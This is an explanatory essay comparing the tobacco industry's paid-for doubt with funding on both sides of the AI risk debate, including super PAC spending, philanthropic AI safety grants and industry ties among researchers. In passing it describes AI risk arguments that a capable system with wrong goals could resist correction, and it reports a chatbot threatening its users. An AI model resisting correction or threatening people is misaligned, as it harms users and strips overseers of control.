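# Funded doubt and funded advocacy: what tobacco, climate, nutrition and drug policy show about writing on AI risk

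## How tobacco companies paid for doubt, and why AI risk writing is compared with it

For more than forty years, the large American cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking causes disease by paying for research and publicity that made the question look unsettled. This method, known as the tobacco strategy, is now the usual comparison when people suspect that money has distorted a scientific dispute, including those over climate, sugar and prescription drugs.

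People now also use the tobacco comparison when they argue about AI risk writing, meaning the papers, reports, books and posts whose authors argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some compare the cigarette makers to people who doubt the danger, others to the writers whom donors pay to describe it, and others to the companies that build AI systems and also warn about them. Judging any of these comparisons requires knowing what the cigarette makers did, and in what order.

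### The evidence, the hotel and the advertisement

In 1939 two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper on the association between smoking and lung cancer. An article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) confirmed the association in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The news then reached the public through a 1952 *Reader's Digest* article called "Cancer by the Carton", and by 1954 demand for cigarettes was falling for the first time since the Depression (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021, *The Grey Hoodie Project*).

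The presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, all the major manufacturers but one took part, and the executives feared for the existence of their industry. Liggett, the exception, joined the effort later. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. They also agreed not to compete for customers by suggesting that their own brands were less risky than the others, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009). This agreement probably mattered as much as the publicity, because a company that advertised a safer cigarette would have been telling the public that the rest were dangerous.

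John Hill, the head of the firm, persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not harmful and promised to pay for objective research by highly regarded scientists. The appeals judges described the industry's stance from that day on as the "open question" position, which held that nobody had proved that cigarettes cause lung cancer and that more research was needed.

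How false was this in January 1954? Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later tried the companies, did not find that science had already settled the matter. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dated the consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964 and held that the evidence was still growing in the decade before it. A careful scientist could have called the link unproven in 1954 and meant it. The companies had less excuse. A Supreme Court brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, quotes Kessler's finding that by the time of the advertisement they had already documented "a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke. (The brief is one party's document, but on this point it reproduces the court's finding.)

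Finding carcinogens in smoke does not prove that they kill smokers, so in 1954 the companies' public statements were closer to what they privately knew than they later became. By July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, was summarising the coming Surgeon General's report for the company and assessing the damage it might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the document as a sign that top executives knew of the dangers by then. The companies continued to say for another three decades that it was an open question whether smoking causes disease.

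### What the research money bought

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to spend the money they had promised. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The sugar industry had already founded its own research body in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

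By 1986 the Council could claim more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept these figures and do not doubt that much of the research was sound. They object to the choice of subjects, because most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that assumed nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous, and favoured projects that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in JAMA, uses the industry's internal papers to trace the lawyers' role in choosing projects.

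Grants for good research on unrelated subjects were useful to the companies even when all the results were accurate. In a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, for example, jurors saw a list of every university and medical school the Council had supported.

The companies also paid for more direct help. Their lawyers used "special projects" and "special accounts" to run research designed to give favourable results and supply witnesses for court cases. The companies created a Center for Indoor Air Research for work on secondhand smoke because, the appeals judges wrote, they wanted the research to appear independent. The industry called this kind of research "marketable science". It also sent doctors a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", an example David Michaels, a professor of public health, gave at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder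 Influence on Health Research* (2023).

Judging by the surviving totals, the tobacco companies spent more on publicity than on science. They paid over $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them publicly for four decades and issued press releases and pamphlets denying any link between smoking and disease. The figure for science, the Council's $130 million, runs only to 1986, so the comparison is rough.

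### "Doubt is our product"

In 1969, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote the most famous sentence in the tobacco industry's files, which said that "doubt is our product" because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Doubt was also a means of establishing a controversy, which the author thought would give the industry a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author, whose identity is a guess, was proposing to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements.

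So the memo was a pitch for an advertising campaign, by someone who believed, or had learned to write as if they believed, that the facts favoured the industry. On its own it would be thin evidence about the research programme, but other industry documents add to it. Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, told the Institute's president in 1972 that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a single strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (reproduced by SourceWatch). A senior Philip Morris executive explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch". Staff at British American Tobacco described an international committee of the companies as a source of "defensive research" that would throw up a smoke screen. These people worked for different organisations and were writing to colleagues, with no reason to incriminate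 themselves.

### How the papers came out, and what the court found

Few outsiders could read such documents before the 1990s. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that served Brown & Williamson, stole a large set of them. Copies reached Congress through the lawyer Dick Scruggs and Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received copies from a sender using the name "Mr. Butts". *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduces a series of papers on the documents that JAMA published in July 1995. Lawsuits and congressional subpoenas then forced the release of far more, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco company documents that anyone can search. In 1998 the companies signed a settlement with most of the American states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate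 members of the scientific community* notes that the settlement's terms dissolved the Council, the Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind but which also allows civil suits. After a nine-month trial without a jury, with 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke were harmful, that nicotine was addictive, that they controlled its delivery, and that they marketed to the young. She also found that they had sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful while knowing they were not, and had suppressed research and documents.

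Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive.

The penalties were light for a ruling of this size. During the trial, an appeals court had decided that the government could not claim the companies' past profits under this law. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals and delay, the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports. Philip Morris and its parent company Altria told reporters that neither the law nor the evidence supported the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. On appeal, however, the companies'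 lawyers disputed the law but not Kessler's findings of fact. The appeals judges upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

### Knowing, saying and paying

The companies' statements were public from the first day, but their funding was only partly visible. The Council advertised its grants, while the Center for Indoor Air Research concealed its backers. Evidence of what the companies knew stayed in their files until Williams and the courts opened them, and that knowledge made the case one of fraud. The appeals judges wrote that they were "not dealing with accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". A company that ran the same advertisements and paid for the same studies in honest ignorance might have misled smokers just as badly, but Kessler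 could not have found that it intended to deceive them.

Accusing a company, a donor or a sceptic of repeating the tobacco strategy therefore requires evidence that they privately believe the opposite of what they say. Such evidence is rare, and in the tobacco case it took a theft and a wave of lawsuits to get it. Evidence of what people say and who pays them is easy to find. Abdalla and Abdalla, who compare technology companies' funding of universities with that of cigarette makers, claim that industry money distorts a field whether or not anyone intends it to. This charge is weaker and easier to support than one of deliberate distortion, which they openly decline to make because they cannot prove it.

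The weaker charge needs its own terms. *Funded doubt* is research or publicity whose funder profits if people think a harm is unproven, and the Frank Statement is the clearest example. *Funded advocacy* is research or publicity whose funder wants a policy or belief to prevail, whether or not the funder profits. Some funded advocacy about tobacco has been on the side of public health. The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, paid for SourceWatch's tobacco pages from 2006 to 2009, including the page that gives the background to the 1969 memo. That funding is a reason to check the page against the memo, which is in the archive, but not a reason to think the page is wrong. A company that pays for warnings about its own product and gains from them is also funding advocacy, because it wants people to believe the harm is real.

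The *funding effect* is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Tobacco in Australia cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal. Of the papers by industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions favourable to the industry and none reached unfavourable ones. A count like this doesn't show whether funding changed the results or only affected which results were published.

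A *conflict of interest* is a tie, financial or other, that could sway a researcher's judgment about the question they study. The scientists on the lawyers' special accounts had one, and the companies cited their conclusions as disinterested without mentioning who had paid. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the whole campaign depended on creating such ties between industry and universities. Adrian Hernandez, who oversees clinical research at Duke University's medical school, used a narrower definition at the National Academies workshop, saying that the mere presence of an interest does not make a conflict. Researchers with no financial stake can still have intellectual interests, which Hernandez warned can shape the design and reporting of a study.

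### The comparison reaches AI

AI risk writing starts from the claim that companies are building systems that may surpass people at most intellectual work, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. According to this argument, a capable enough system with the wrong goals could resist correction and do irreversible damage. Other writers worry more about people using AI to make weapons or seize power. The writers include philosophers and computer scientists at universities, researchers at charities such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, forecasters, bloggers, and employees of the AI companies. Philanthropic donors pay for much of the work published outside the companies, so critics often describe the whole literature as donor-funded. This is now only partly true, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind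 also publish and fund research on the subject. In 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the argument about money and AI is about a neighbouring field, AI ethics, where the tobacco comparison is already used. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender ask philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. They stress that the tobacco strategy can work within the normal rules of academic life. Without buying a false result, a company can fund research on questions whose answers suit it, as when a soda maker supports research on exercise.

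Victor Kumar, replying in the comments, did not object to disclosure but thought the comparison misleading. He wrote that most work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, and that professional and social incentives distort the field more than company money does, and in the opposite direction. Callender answered that company-funded work can do damage even when it is a small share of the research. Public and non-profit sources paid for most of the research that linked tobacco to lung cancer, and a few sponsored climate contrarians still had a large effect.

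Callender's reply answers the claim that a few sponsored papers are harmless, but it does not address Kumar's other point, that a field can lean one way without a company paying it to. The tobacco record also cannot show which side of a current dispute deserves suspicion. By 1964, researchers had many cases of disease and death among smokers to examine. The catastrophe that AI risk writers describe has not happened, so an outsider has no comparable cases for checking whether the doubters or the alarmed are distorting the evidence.

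People who compare writing on AI risk with the tobacco companies' campaign draw four different conclusions. Some say that sceptics of AI risk resemble the tobacco side, because they call for more proof while an industry profits from the delay. Others say that AI risk writers do, because donors who already believed in the danger have funded so much of the literature. A third group says that AI companies profit from the warnings, which make their products sound powerful and may lead to rules that shut out competitors. A fourth says that the funding doesn't matter, because an argument is good or bad regardless of who paid for it.

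## The view that doubt about AI risk repeats the tobacco strategy

People who compare AI sceptics to the tobacco side think it matters little whether a particular sceptic is sincere. An industry that profits from delay can pay to spread calls for delay, fund the academics who study its products, and withhold data that would help show whether worries about those products are justified.

### What Seth Baum expected in 2018

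Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, developed the comparison in a 2018 paper, when there was still little to compare. He wrote about people who doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will be built or would be dangerous. He called scepticism *intellectual* when the sceptic wants to understand the question better, and *politicized* when someone voices it in public to achieve something else, such as heading off a regulation. A statement can be both, as Baum conceded, and outsiders cannot see the motive behind it.

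Baum had several reasons to expect politicized doubt. Large corporations were developing advanced AI and might one day have profits to protect. Computer scientists already had a tradition of doubt, dating from the decades when grand promises about AI failed and the field lost its funding, so the corporations would not need to invent sceptics. Many of the experts best placed to judge the danger were also building the technology, and Baum compared consulting them to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco whether it causes cancer. The uncertainty would also last, because nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the fairly simple physics behind climate projections, and testing a superintelligence for danger could itself cause the disaster.

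Baum found only hints of politicized scepticism, though. The sceptics were not running advertising campaigns or spending large sums, and they mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, in which only two dismissed the risks. He did not assume that politicized scepticism would do harm if it emerged, since the sceptics might be right or might defeat a bad regulation.

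### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The advertising campaigns began seven years later. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched Leading the Future, a network of nonprofits and super PACs, with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The model for Leading the Future was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against one Senate candidate in California and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio (Fortune, 2025).

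Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and Brockman and his wife Anna contributed $50 million, most of it for Republicans. The donors' totals appear to cover all their political giving. OpenAI says it has no affiliation with the network and has given it nothing, according to a WIRED report quoted in the newsletter Obsolete.

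Futurism's *Influencer Era* reports that Meta set up a super PAC that aimed to spend $65 million on candidates for state office. A Fox News headline described a new pro-AI group, backed by allies of President Trump, that planned to spend $100 million.

Leading the Future also has an issue-advertising offshoot, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as a multimillion-dollar push for federal rules in place of state ones. Build American AI also paid social media creators. According to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*, viewers would see a lifestyle creator sharing a personal opinion, but not who had paid for it.

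The same article recounts an investigation by Tyler Johnston of the publication Model Republic into The Wire by Acutus, a news site that published 94 articles in its first months without telling readers who owned or edited it. A wiki article on doc.surf says that the investigation linked the site to Leading the Future, but a wiki article is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, had earlier pointed to similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He said that the similarities "hint at" a coordinated effort, but they do not show that anyone paid for it.

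The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI law and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, which he lost. But Public First, a rival network funded partly by Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records and found a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. By either count, Bores's allies had money to respond.

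After the primaries both networks grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. He attributed the retreat to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs.

By NDTV Profit's count, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. That win rate makes the network look more effective than it was, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the candidates the network backed in competitive races lost. The biggest loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Estimates of what the network and a linked super PAC spent on her campaign range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Public First spent more than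 $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

If Leading the Future hoped to reassure the public about AI, it failed. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to unseat two years earlier, won a Senate race in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

### Lobbying and funded doubt

Most of this was ordinary politics. An advertisement can praise a friendly candidate or attack Bores without mentioning any danger from AI, let alone calling it unproven. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, says that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money there did more to shape candidates' approach to AI policy. That is lobbying through elections. The advertisements for federal rules are lobbying too, since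 someone who takes the danger seriously can still prefer one national law to fifty state laws. An industry can get bad laws passed this way, but not by changing what anyone believes about the evidence.

A message is harder to judge when the group behind it hides its role. Here the resemblance to the tobacco companies is closer, because they also wanted some of their work to look independent. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs linked to AI had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas under generic names that did not indicate a connection to the industry. But concealment does not turn a message into funded doubt. A paid creator who tells followers that America should build more AI is advertising, whereas telling them that fears of AI are exaggerated would be spreading funded doubt.

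The clearest example of funded doubt from this camp is an essay on AI policy that Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published through his firm in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his argument that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. He wrote that discussion of this added risk still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI companies and stands to profit if people agree with him. But his employer was obvious to every reader, there is no sign that he privately believed the opposite, and funded doubt can still be correct.

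The reporting on these campaigns describes nothing like the tobacco companies' research programme, which produced thousands of scientific papers. Leading the Future is closer to the Tobacco Institute, which handled publicity. AI companies also lack the unity of the cigarette makers, who agreed in 1953 not to compete on safety. The heads of three leading AI companies have publicly called extinction a risk worth taking seriously, and one of those companies funds campaigns against Leading the Future.

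Baum partly answered this. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed that the climate was warming while the company's publicity cast doubt on it, so a company can acknowledge a danger and still pay for doubt about it. The AI executives, however, made their admissions in public, where opponents can quote them.

The people who run Leading the Future told the *Wall Street Journal* that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that their network would be the "counterforce", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

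### Asking for more evidence

Casado was one of many people who called for "evidence-based" AI policy in 2024. Members of Congress used the argument against a California bill on the most advanced AI systems, and so did Governor Gavin Newsom when he vetoed it. Casper and colleagues think that such calls, whatever their intent, can serve the same purpose as calls for more research did in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate. They present three unsigned quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask the reader to guess the sources: a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the congressional letter about the California bill, and the physicist Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990.

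The exercise is effective but proves less than it seems to, because anyone who honestly thought the evidence for a new danger was weak would use the same words. Some people in this camp are academics with their own reasons for doubt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, for example, argue that estimates of the risk mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating the camp as a single bloc. Baum found that most of the sceptics he discussed had no apparent ties to industry. He worried that others would make political use of honest doubt, and for that reason suggested that sceptics turn down some invitations to speak.

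Casper and colleagues make a more specific complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which calls for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

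The seventeen people who wrote the article should have named the companies. But nobody has shown that a company paid for it, so this is a case of undisclosed conflicts of interest, not funded doubt. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry. Two of the seventeen, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, helped write the index of company transparency that Casper and colleagues cite to show that AI companies have become secretive.

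Their most useful point is about when a lack of evidence is a fair reason to wait. They separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what a company may do with an AI system, from *process* regulation, which governs how the company works, for example by requiring it to register large models, assess their risks or report accidents. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, which may be expensive and turn out to be pointless, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting rule, because the reports would supply the evidence. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against its campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green's "always" is too strong for their own distinction, under which weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban.

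Bores's law in New York is mostly process regulation, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A person who wanted better evidence should find this kind of law the easiest to accept, yet Leading the Future responded to it by spending more on defeating Bores than on any other race. This is the strongest point in favour of the tobacco comparison. The network can answer that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state, an argument that does not depend on evidence. Casper and colleagues are also rather quick to call the cost of process rules negligible, since their own list of fifteen includes independent risk assessments, which can involve much more than paperwork.

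### Industry ties among researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla think that technology companies, like cigarette makers, gain four things by funding universities: a responsible image, influence over the institutions, some say in what individual scientists study, and a supply of sympathetic academics. They looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and were able to determine the funding history of 149. Of those, 77 (52 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors with at least one paper on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 percent). When they also counted past jobs, internships and student fellowships, it rose to 32 of 33.

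The last figure is the most striking but the least reliable, because it leaves out 16 professors about whom Abdalla and Abdalla had too little information. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65 percent. Their tables also show that 48 of the 83 AI researchers with known funding had taken company money, which is again 58 percent. The companies seem to fund people who write about ethics at the same rate as other AI researchers, so there is no sign in these numbers of a special effort to win over the critics. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

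They say openly that they chose tobacco because colleagues who first read the paper could not see how funding might sway research, and took it more seriously once cigarettes came up. That may be good teaching, but the comparison was chosen to arouse suspicion, so it is not evidence that the suspicion is justified. Google has used the same reasoning when it suited the company, dismissing a nonprofit's critical research because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group.

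Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, made a more careful count in a neighbouring field. They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding, employment and collaboration with company staff, but only within the three to five years for which the journal asked authors to report their interests. They found that 49 percent of the articles had a tie to industry, but only 20 percent revealed one to readers. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

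Only 21 percent of authors had a link, and the top tenth accounted for 79 percent of all years of company support. Of the papers that had an academic editor, about a third had one with recent ties, and the published articles mentioned none of those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that four in five papers had a tie somewhere among authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because they had to assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

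The count probably misses many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had shown only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But their definition of a tie is broad. A joint paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the new article is about Twitter.

Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. A social media company might well prefer that balance, but the researchers could not tell whether industry money had changed anyone's research interests or had gone to people who already had those interests. A recent tie doesn't mean that a company paid for the article, so the study measures conflicts of interest, some of which may involve funded doubt. A similar count of articles on AI risk could give a different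 result, partly because many people who write about that subject work openly for AI companies.

### Data that only the companies hold

Scientists could study whether smoking causes cancer without help from Philip Morris. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who study technology often need the industry's help. The paper compares this to a situation in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

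The evidence for this view comes mainly from social media companies. Academics who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data. After writing several papers with it, they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There was no sign that Meta had done this on purpose, but nobody outside the company could have checked. During a joint study of the 2020 American election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which it had not disclosed when the study's results came out. X told some researchers to delete the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month.

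Companies can also apply a looser standard of proof to good news. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers reported benefits if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10 percent of the time. In the election study, people who left the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Trump, a result chance alone would produce 1.5 percent of the time. The researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, which raised the 1.5 percent to 7.6 percent, and treated the effect as not significant. The adjustment was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta did not hold the benefits to the same standard.

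There are fewer examples from AI. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Withholding such information is closer to the suppression of research that Judge Kessler found in the tobacco case than to funded doubt, because nobody is paying for research or publicity. As in the tobacco case, outsiders would probably need a leak or a lawsuit to prove that information was suppressed.

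AI companies have results from tests on systems they have not released. These results cannot prove a catastrophe that has not happened, but they could show whether the systems have begun to behave as AI risk writers predicted. A company that kept such results secret while telling regulators to wait for better evidence would be following the tobacco companies' example more closely than any super PAC has.

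## The view that donors have paid for a one-sided literature on AI risk

Other critics apply the tobacco comparison to the people warning about AI risk. They say that a few wealthy donors, who already believed AI might destroy humanity, paid for the institutes, fellowships and careers behind most current writing on AI risk. If the critics are right, the number of alarming reports reflects what the donors believe and is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

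Müller and Spielkamp, who write for AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, give a fairly moderate version of this view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks matter but complain that "outsized resources" go to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to calculate how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They point out that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives an expected loss larger than any present harm. A donor who accepts that calculation has reason to spend heavily on AI risk even if the evidence is thin.

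This would be funded advocacy in the terms used for tobacco. Nobody has produced a document in which the donors privately call AI harmless, so the charge against them is bias rather than fraud.

### What the donors buy

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving agrees with its critics that it has been influential. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

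Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field was so small in its early years that most of the money went to training people and starting research centres. His example is MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety. Its forerunner received $250,000 in 2019, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies and in government institutes.

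Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, $68 million over three years.

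Coefficient Giving's staff encourage existing grantees to plan for bigger budgets and higher salaries, and they consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist. A typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety, which cannot have left much time for outside review.

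In a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving describes extinction as a plausible result of rapid progress but says the extent of the risk is still debated. Applicants do not have to accept a particular estimate. According to Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant*, a programme for training, events and media also covers contributions to the debate about AI's "positive and negative" effects. But the money is meant to help humanity get through these risks, so a person who thinks they are imaginary has less to apply for.

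In his letter, Berger also cites Epoch's index of AI capabilities among his reasons for believing that AI is advancing fast, and his organisation is a major funder of Epoch. So the donor pays for some of the measurements that persuade it to spend more. Others can check these measurements, which makes the problem less serious, because Epoch publishes its results and rival groups test the same AI systems.

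Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Like Moskovitz, he has invested in the AI company Anthropic. His priorities include certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers. The fund's assessors may also consider work outside these priorities. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve assessors each estimated the value of giving an applicant more money. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each assessor, software combined their estimates with his weightings, and he could adjust the result.

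Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.3 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share for AI at 86 percent. The largest award, about $2 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how AI could develop. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would each receive about $1.6 million, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would receive $783,000. Some of this money depends on the recipients finding matching donations.

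Two of the six assessors on the main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. Their panel recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's award, and a different panel recommended the rest, so there is no sign that they used their position to enrich their own institute. But the field is small enough that some of the people who judge applications also lead organizations that apply.

The Future of Life Institute, best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, spent about $46 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its *2025 Grants* lists a project called "Unmasking AI", whose stated goals are "driving public awareness and influencing policy". This is a clear case of funded advocacy, although the project also covers the relationship between technology companies and governments. The institute says that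 its largest donor, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, has no role in its decisions.

In the bulletin's table of AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the money given in 2025. The table omits the Future of Life Institute and counts some money twice, and its compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses. Even so, much of the field depends on the fortune of the couple who fund Coefficient Giving.

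Industry funding is growing too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Tallinn and several foundations in backing a research fund of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The bulletin estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025. If it does, a part-owner of an AI company will be among the largest funders.

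### What the critics found and what they inferred

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the main scholarly study of the AI safety community. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and concludes that these sustain a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It describes a hypothetical student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company, keeps up with safety research on the community's forums, and eventually notices that the same community has informed each of these major decisions.

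Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community works and did not try to measure what its members would have believed without the money. They also deliberately left out the rival community of AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Without a comparison, it is difficult to know how unusual the AI safety community is, since most academic fields also have their own meetings, prizes and career paths.

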